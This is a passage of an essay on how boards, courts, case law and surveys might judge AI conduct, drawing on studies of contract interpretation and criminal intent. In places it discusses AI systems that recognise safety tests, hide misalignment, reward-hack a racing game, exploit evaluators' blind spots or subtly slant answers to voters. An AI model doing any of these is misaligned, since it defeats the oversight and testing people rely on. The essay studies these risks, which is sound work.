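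The precedents also cover less than the premise suggests, because boards and courts often answer a narrower question than the moral one. They have long experience of deciding whether someone gave consent or deceived a customer, but very little of deciding what an autonomous, superhuman system should do with the far future, which was Herd's main worry.

Another objection is that a body judging AI conduct might lack a court's authority. In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri draws on Robert Post's view that people trust judges partly because judges belong to the community whose values they interpret. Abiri also cites Tom Tyler, whose research found that the public judges legal authorities largely by whether their procedures seem fair and whether they explain their decisions. A panel of experts hired by an AI company could copy a court's procedures and still lack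 the public's trust, especially among users in other countries. The company could act on the panel's verdicts, but the people affected might see no reason to accept them.

The second premise, that AI conduct raises questions of the same kind, holds for much of what AI systems do. People have judged misleading advertisements and thefts from elderly relatives for centuries, and an AI's part in them is not a new moral problem. Legislators have begun to rely on the comparison between AI and human conduct. Kolt and colleagues point to laws in California and New York that refer to AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

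Judgments of human conduct often depend on what the person was thinking, but Kolt and colleagues accept that legal concepts such as intent may not suit AI. An evaluator could instead judge only the act and its foreseeable effects, much as a research board judges a plan and not the scientist's motives. But this approach could fail to distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, since both can consist of the same words, and that distinction matters to anyone trying to predict whether the system will mislead people again.

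Some AI conduct also has no close human counterpart. A newspaper columnist who slants an article towards one candidate does nothing very serious. If one AI system slants its answers just as slightly for half the voters in a country, it could decide an election, even though each answer would pass a test designed for columnists. An evaluator that judged answers one at a time, as a court judges disputes, would miss the harm.

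Even if both premises were entirely true, they would show only that somebody can give usable verdicts on AI conduct. They would not show that the evaluator could see enough of the conduct, that a system trained on the verdicts would acquire good values, or that values are as easy to check as intentions.

### How well institutions judge intentions

The case for intent alignment compares intentions with values, so it would be unfair to examine institutions' mistakes in judging values while assuming that intentions are easy to judge. To check intent alignment, an outsider would have to find out what the operator meant and whether the AI was trying to do it. Courts face the first question in contract disputes and something close to the second in criminal trials.

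American courts treat the parties' intent as the main guide to a contract's meaning, and usually infer that intent from the ordinary meaning of the words. Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, tested whether people agree on the ordinary meaning. They questioned 120 people in a queue at a park and 64 judges at a conference. Each read about one of two insurance disputes of a kind that had divided courts. In one, workers fell ill after breathing contaminated sand, and the question was whether "pollution" had caused the illness. In the other, a dynamite blast a quarter of a mile away damaged a house, and the question was whether "earth movement" had caused the damage. The last column of the table is calculated from the answers.

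| Disputed term | Who answered | Yes | No | Can't decide | Chance that two people with definite answers would contradict each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution | 33 judges | 4 | 20 | 9 | 29% |
| Pollution | 60 laypeople | 27 | 25 | 8 | 51% |
| Earth movement | 31 judges | 7 | 22 | 2 | 38% |
| Earth movement | 60 laypeople | 24 | 24 | 12 | 51% |

In the three comparisons of English research committees, two committees had a 39 to 51 percent chance of disagreeing. The judges disagreed somewhat less often, and the laypeople disagreed about as often as the most divided committees. Researchers chose difficult cases in both fields, so the figures don't show how often evaluators would disagree over a routine contract or study. Ordinary meaning is also only a substitute for what the parties to a contract intended. If a court finds the wording unclear, it can hear evidence about their negotiations,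 which might lead judges to agree more often.

People also tended to overestimate how many others shared their reading. The seven judges who thought the blast was earth movement expected, on average, 71 percent of judges to agree with them, but only 23 percent did. This can affect a case's result, because a judge who thinks the wording is clear may refuse to hear further evidence of what the parties meant.

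In *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation* (2023), Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues repeated the test with 1,380 people and many more insurance terms. In one of their stories, a policy covered damage "from" winds of at least 55 miles an hour, and such a wind drove lake waves into a house. On disputed cases like this one, people overestimated the share of others who agreed with them by about 15 percentage points, though the figure varied widely between cases. The researchers made similar mistakes. In one set of stories, they thought the policy plainly did not apply, but only 72 percent of the answers rejected the claim.

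Criminal law requires jurors to judge what a defendant was thinking. The Model Penal Code, which has shaped the criminal law of most American states, distinguishes acts that are purposeful, knowing, reckless and negligent. A hunter who kills someone while trying to shoot a bird acted knowingly if he fired through the person to reach the bird, but recklessly if he fired just over the person's head. That distinction can greatly affect his sentence.

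In *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Shen, Hoffman and colleagues gave 201 people 30 short scenarios and the legal definitions, and asked them to match each scenario to a definition. Participants correctly identified 78 percent of the purposeful acts and 88 percent of the blameless ones, but only 50 percent of the knowing acts, 48 percent of the negligent ones and 40 percent of the reckless ones. Guessing would have given about 20 percent. In a separate experiment, people chose punishments for knowing and reckless versions of the same act. The punishments differed significantly in only six of 30 pairs, and in one of those six, people punished the reckless version more harshly.

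The participants had an easier task than jurors in one respect, because the scenarios signalled the defendant's state of mind with phrases that no witness would use, such as "consciously aware of a substantial risk". But jurors can discuss a case with each other, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their own wording may have blurred the line between knowing and reckless acts.

A more recent preprint, *Modeling guilty minds*, reports an experiment in which 212 people inferred a smuggler's state of mind from behaviour and circumstances, such as whether anyone had offered payment. Their judgments of knowledge followed a different pattern from their judgments of recklessness. This suggests that laypeople treat the two as separate categories, but it doesn't show that they chose the right one.

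Purpose is the category closest to intent alignment, which concerns whether the AI was trying to do what its operator wanted. People recognised purpose fairly well, but still missed more than a fifth of purposeful acts in scenarios written to make the purpose clear. An AI's aims may be harder to infer than a person's. Kolt and colleagues cite research in which AI systems recognised that they were being tested for safety, and other research in which systems concealed their misalignment.

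### Asking the operator

Herd's point that an AI system can check with its operator before it acts is a good reply to all this. A juror can't do that and has to reconstruct what a stranger was thinking months earlier. If the insurer and its customer had discussed dynamite when they signed the policy, they wouldn't have needed a judge to interpret "earth movement".

Asking for clarification works only if someone notices that something is unclear. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an English case of 1864, a buyer agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships had that name, and one sailed in October and the other in December. The price of cotton fell before the second ship arrived, and the buyer refused its cargo. The court accepted that the two sides had never had the same deal in mind, so there was no contract. Either side could have prevented the dispute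 by asking which ship the other meant, but the wording had seemed clear.

An AI system that is confident it understands its operator's instructions will not ask what they mean. In 2023, Waldon and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict where people would disagree about an insurance policy. It could not do so reliably, though it improved after seeing examples. Current models are much more capable, but a system that understands language better than its operator may still be too sure of what the operator had in mind.

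An operator's word is also less reliable after something has gone wrong. Courts do not treat a contract as unclear just because the parties disagree about it, since a party with a good lawyer could always claim to have meant something else. An operator whose AI agent has broken the law has the same incentive to claim that the agent misunderstood. A written record of the instructions, and of the agent's questions about them, would be better evidence than the operator's later account.

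Sometimes the operator has not formed an intention that it could report. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to cut delivery costs, and the agent finds that the cheapest way is to stop serving a poor district. The managers may never have thought of this. When the agent asks them, they have to make a value judgment about whether abandoning the district is acceptable.

The operator also can't settle whether the AI was trying to follow the instruction. Like anyone else, the operator has to rely on the AI's behaviour and whatever researchers can learn about its internal workings.

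The advantage of intent alignment is therefore limited. It is greatest when an operator watches a system carry out short, easily reversed tasks, and smallest when the system works alone for days in situations nobody foresaw. Even if a system were perfectly obedient, value evaluators would still be needed to judge whether the operator's instructions were acceptable to the people they affected.

### More conduct than a committee can review

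A research board can read every study it is responsible for. Trace and Kolstoe report that England has 67 research ethics committees, each considering about six studies at a monthly meeting. Together they review some 4,800 a year. If an AI system had ten million conversations a day, a body with the committees' combined capacity would need a year to review the conversations that took place in about 40 seconds. It could therefore judge only samples of the system's conduct or the rules behind it.

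A random sample often misses rare faults. If the system gave dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, or 1,000 times a day, a random sample of 4,800 conversations would have only about a 38 percent chance of including an example. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one, the body would have to review about 30,000 conversations, which would take more than six years. If it reviewed 4,800 and found no dangerous advice, it could be 95 percent confident only that the rate was below about one in 1,600.

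Reviewers would find far more faults if an automatic filter chose the conversations. Suppose a filter flags 1 percent of conversations and catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones. About one flagged conversation in 125 would then be dangerous, and 4,800 reviews would find about 38 dangerous conversations. But the reviewers would never see the dangerous conversations the filter missed, which might be of a different and worse kind. The filter's designers would also have decided which conduct deserves attention.

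A body that judges AI conduct could judge rules instead of individual conversations, as a court does when it strikes down a statute. A single ruling on when a system may discuss lethal doses of medicine would apply to every conversation on the subject. Reviewers would still need to sample conversations to find out whether the system followed the rule.

AI conduct is easier to examine than human conduct in one important way, because an evaluator can put a model in the same situation a thousand times, which no court can do with a defendant. To find out whether a system treats loan applicants differently because of their race, reviewers could change only the race in each application and compare the answers. Copies of the same model also behave alike, so a verdict on one copy is evidence about the others. A small body could therefore achieve more by designing good tests than by reading ordinary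 conversations, unless the system behaved differently when it recognised a test.

AI models could also act as the evaluators, which would allow an almost unlimited number of verdicts. Abiri doubts that such verdicts would deserve authority and gives the example of Delphi, an early system that the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence trained on 1.7 million moral judgments by Americans. Its answer to "Can I kill a tyrant?" was that this was wrong, but capitalizing the "t" in "tyrant" changed the answer to okay.

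Delphi is several years old, so its sensitivity to a capital letter is weak evidence about current models. Abiri's other objection does not depend on how capable the model is. Post compares AI decisions to those of a jury that reports public opinion when its duty is to reach its own judgment. A model that predicts what most people would say might be more consistent than any committee, but it would reproduce the majority's prejudices as well as its good sense.

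### Training on verdicts

Ethics boards and courts mostly judge conduct that has a purpose other than winning their approval. A scientist, for example, seeks approval in order to run a study. But a developer could train an AI system on an evaluator's verdicts, rewarding it whenever the evaluator approves of what it does. The system could then learn the evaluator's mistaken judgments along with the sound ones.

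Gabriel describes a simple case of this problem. Researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for its score. The score was a reasonable measure of good play until a system was trained to maximise it. The AI learned to collect points by driving in circles, and it never finished the race.

An evaluator's verdicts could fail in the same way. Suppose an evaluator judges advice correctly except that it approves any answer that quotes an official-looking source. Before training, one answer in 1,000 gives bad advice and quotes such a source, so the evaluator is right 99.9 percent of the time. If the AI system then learns that these quotations win approval and uses them to support bad advice in a fifth of its answers, the evaluator's accuracy falls to 80 percent, even though its standard has not changed. The original figure would have been correct, but only for answers given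 before the system adapted to the evaluator.

Human applicants also adapt to the bodies that judge them. Researchers learn what their board likes to see in a consent form, and companies learn which bankruptcy court suits them. But a scientist submits only a few protocols a year, while an AI developer can train a model over a vast number of attempts and reward every one that happens to exploit a weakness in the body's judgment.

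Training an AI system on evaluators' verdicts changes which of the older institutions' faults matter most. When evaluators disagree at random, their errors largely cancel out over many verdicts and the system learns something close to their average, but it also learns any bias they all share. A system trained on the consistent verdicts of North Carolina's eugenics board, for example, would have learned the board's prejudices. Much of the research on ethics boards measures their disagreements, which may be the less serious problem for training.

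A developer could guard against some of this by keeping one group of evaluators out of the training process. If the system's approval rate rose only among the evaluators whose verdicts it had trained on, it would probably have learned to exploit one of their weaknesses. The comparison would not reveal a weakness that both groups shared. Gabriel mentions another precaution, a quantilizer, which makes a system indifferent between the options in a top tier so that it does not always pursue the highest-scoring one. That should make it less likely to choose an option that scores well only because of a scoring error.

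Boards and courts also mostly set limits, whereas training of this kind rewards a system for raising a score. Gabriel suggests that such training is better suited to moral theories that maximise some good than to theories of rights, which rule out certain acts whatever their benefits. If a developer turns a prohibition into a low score, the system may learn to violate it when doing so earns enough reward elsewhere.

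### Timing, remedies and secrecy

A research board can judge a study in advance because the protocol describes what the researchers will do. Nobody can write an equally complete protocol for an AI system that will respond to millions of unforeseen requests. A court can wait until it knows what happened, but by then an AI agent may have done irreversible harm in a few seconds. A body that judges AI conduct would probably have to combine the two approaches by reviewing rules and test results before release, requiring the system to stop and ask before certain actions, and ruling on difficult cases afterwards.

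Approval given before release would also go out of date when the developer changed the model. The Zurich researchers switched to personalised arguments without returning to their committee, and an AI company could make equally important changes after a review. Someone other than the company would have to decide which changes required a new review.

Courts can fine people, imprison them or order them to pay compensation. These remedies don't work on an AI system, which has no property to lose and, as Kolt and colleagues note, is not currently a legal actor with duties of its own. An evaluator could instead order the developer to retrain, restrict or withdraw the system. Retraining can correct every copy of a model at once, whereas courts have no way to correct all human offenders together. But a person who loses a case usually understands which similar acts to avoid, while a retrained model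 may generalize too narrowly or too broadly. For example, a model retrained after a ruling about one dangerous dose might refuse to discuss medicines at all.

Retraining also does nothing for someone the system has already harmed, so the evaluator or a court would have to decide who should pay.

Courts publish their reasons, but a published ruling on AI conduct might reveal private conversations or trade secrets, or show how someone got an AI to help with a poison. A published test case also loses much of its value, because developers can train their systems to pass it. But if the body judging AI conduct kept everything secret, outsiders could not tell whether it was consistent or whether it favoured the company that paid it. One compromise would be to publish the reasoning, keep current tests secret and release each test after replacing it, as examination boards do with old papers.

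### Committees modelled on research boards

Several writers have proposed review bodies for AI that borrow from existing ones. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) draws most heavily on institutional biosafety committees, which review genetic engineering experiments at American universities and laboratories. These committees sort organisms and toxins into four risk groups and give the most dangerous work the closest scrutiny. Jordan proposes four similar groups for AI. The first includes algorithms that adjust a game to its player, the second includes programs that help doctors with diagnosis, the third includes systems that form emotional bonds with people, and the fourth includes a self-replicating superintelligence.

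Local committees would have at least seven members, including AI specialists and someone from outside the institution, and would send the riskiest projects to a federal committee. A public register, like those for clinical trials, would list every project. Jordan wants the committees to assess only the risk and type of harm from particular projects, not the overall value of AI research.

Fixed risk groups might correct one fault of research boards, which have disagreed about how closely to examine the same low-risk study. A register could also discourage evaluator shopping if it recorded refusals. But the groups work best for systems with a single purpose. A general-purpose model can play games, suggest diagnoses and keep lonely people company, so it belongs in at least three groups. The committees would also review research projects rather than a product's later conduct. Each institution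 would still run the committee that reviewed its own staff.

Jordan acknowledges hazards including capture by powerful interests, one-sided membership, weak enforcement, and a central body with more projects than it can handle. The biosafety system is also not a fully settled model. Its national committee used to hold public hearings on particularly worrying projects, but the National Institutes of Health gave it a broader advisory role in April 2019, a few months before Jordan's proposal appeared. Jordan also asks who would "wear the orange jumpsuit" if an approved project went badly wrong, but doesn't choose between the researcher, the official who answers for the institution and the review board.

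*Governing AI-driven health research* (Friesen et al., 2021) examines whether existing research ethics boards can oversee health research that uses AI, and recommends ways to adapt them. These boards already have the legal power to stop many studies. Adapting them would not cover AI systems outside health research, however, and there would still be no accepted measure of how well the boards protect people.

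*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices that a company has to make when designing a board, about its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. The board could oversee the release of models, receive reports from whistleblowers or interpret the company's ethical principles in particular cases. For example, it might rule that releasing an easily misused model would breach a promise to "be socially beneficial". Companies tend to write such principles in vague terms, and such rulings would gradually make their meaning clearer.

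Schuett and colleagues think that a board's interpretations would do more to reduce risk if they were binding and the principles were public. People could ignore the advice of the Zurich committee and Axon's board, a weakness that these two features would address. But part-time members may not have time to examine a company's risk management properly, and staff may take less care if they assume the board will catch their mistakes. Schuett and colleagues also warn of "ethics washing", in which a company uses its principles mainly for public relations. Even a board with binding powers is open to capture if the company can choose its members and end its contract. Investigators have looked for this kind of capture in commercial research boards.

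### Public constitutions, case law and surveys

Abiri would give more of the authority to the public. Citizens would help write a constitution for AI, and "AI courts" would apply it to particular cases and build up case law. Case law is one possible way to keep a deployed model's principles up to date, since developers can't retrain the model every time a new question arises. Unlike a company's own list of principles, this system would involve people the company did not choose, and its published rulings would settle questions that general wording leaves open.

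Judges would still disagree about how to apply the constitution, as they do with the US Constitution. Researchers could at least measure the disagreement if cases were assigned to judges at random and the court published each judge's decisions. Public authorship would not guarantee good values, since elected legislators passed North Carolina's sterilisation laws. It is also unclear which public should write the constitution for a system used worldwide. Großmann's objection to fair procedures also applies, because somebody has to design the process before the public can take part.

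Other researchers would collect cases without creating a court. Kolt and colleagues cite work by Feng and colleagues (2023) and by Chen and Zhang (2025) on repositories of past decisions that could guide AI systems in new situations. A shared repository would supply the common precedents that research boards lack. But if it recorded the premature-baby trial only as "approved", a system would not learn that three committees thought opt-out consent was wrong. Recording the split and both sides' reasons would show that the question was still open. The system would also need to recognize, as a judge does, when a precedent does not apply to a new case.

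Under legal alignment, as Kolt and colleagues describe it, AI systems would follow the existing legal rules that apply to humans in the same position, whether or not those rules formally bind the AI. They could also interpret vague principles using lawyers' methods. Some scholars would go further and change the law to place duties directly on AI systems. These proposals avoid the weakest feature of company boards, because the company does not write the standard. But they would also carry over the law's defects, such as the old sentencing ratio for crack and powder cocaine.

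A body that judges AI conduct would still face disagreement over interpretation. Judges who stick closely to a text and judges who look to its purpose can reach opposite results, and Kolt and colleagues list the choice between these methods among the decisions designers would have to make. To avoid this problem with contracts, Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz (2017) propose in *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments* that a court put the disputed wording to a large representative sample of the public and adopt the meaning a majority supports.

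A survey would make results depend much less on the judge. If 52 percent of the public favoured one reading, a random sample of 1,000 people would show the same majority about 90 percent of the time. Surveys suit contracts because the ordinary meaning of a word depends on how people use it, which surveys can measure. But whether an act is right does not depend on how many people approve of it, so a survey about values would give a consistent verdict without much assurance that it was correct.

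Designers would also have to decide which country's law an AI system follows. According to Kolt and colleagues, the options include the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, or where its developer or user is based. They also leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose. If developers could choose, or could change which law applies by moving their servers, they could pick the most convenient one, much as large American companies once chose to file for bankruptcy in Delaware. Applying the law of the place where the affected people live would make this harder, but a system with users in 100 countries would have to follow the laws of all of them, including some unjust ones.
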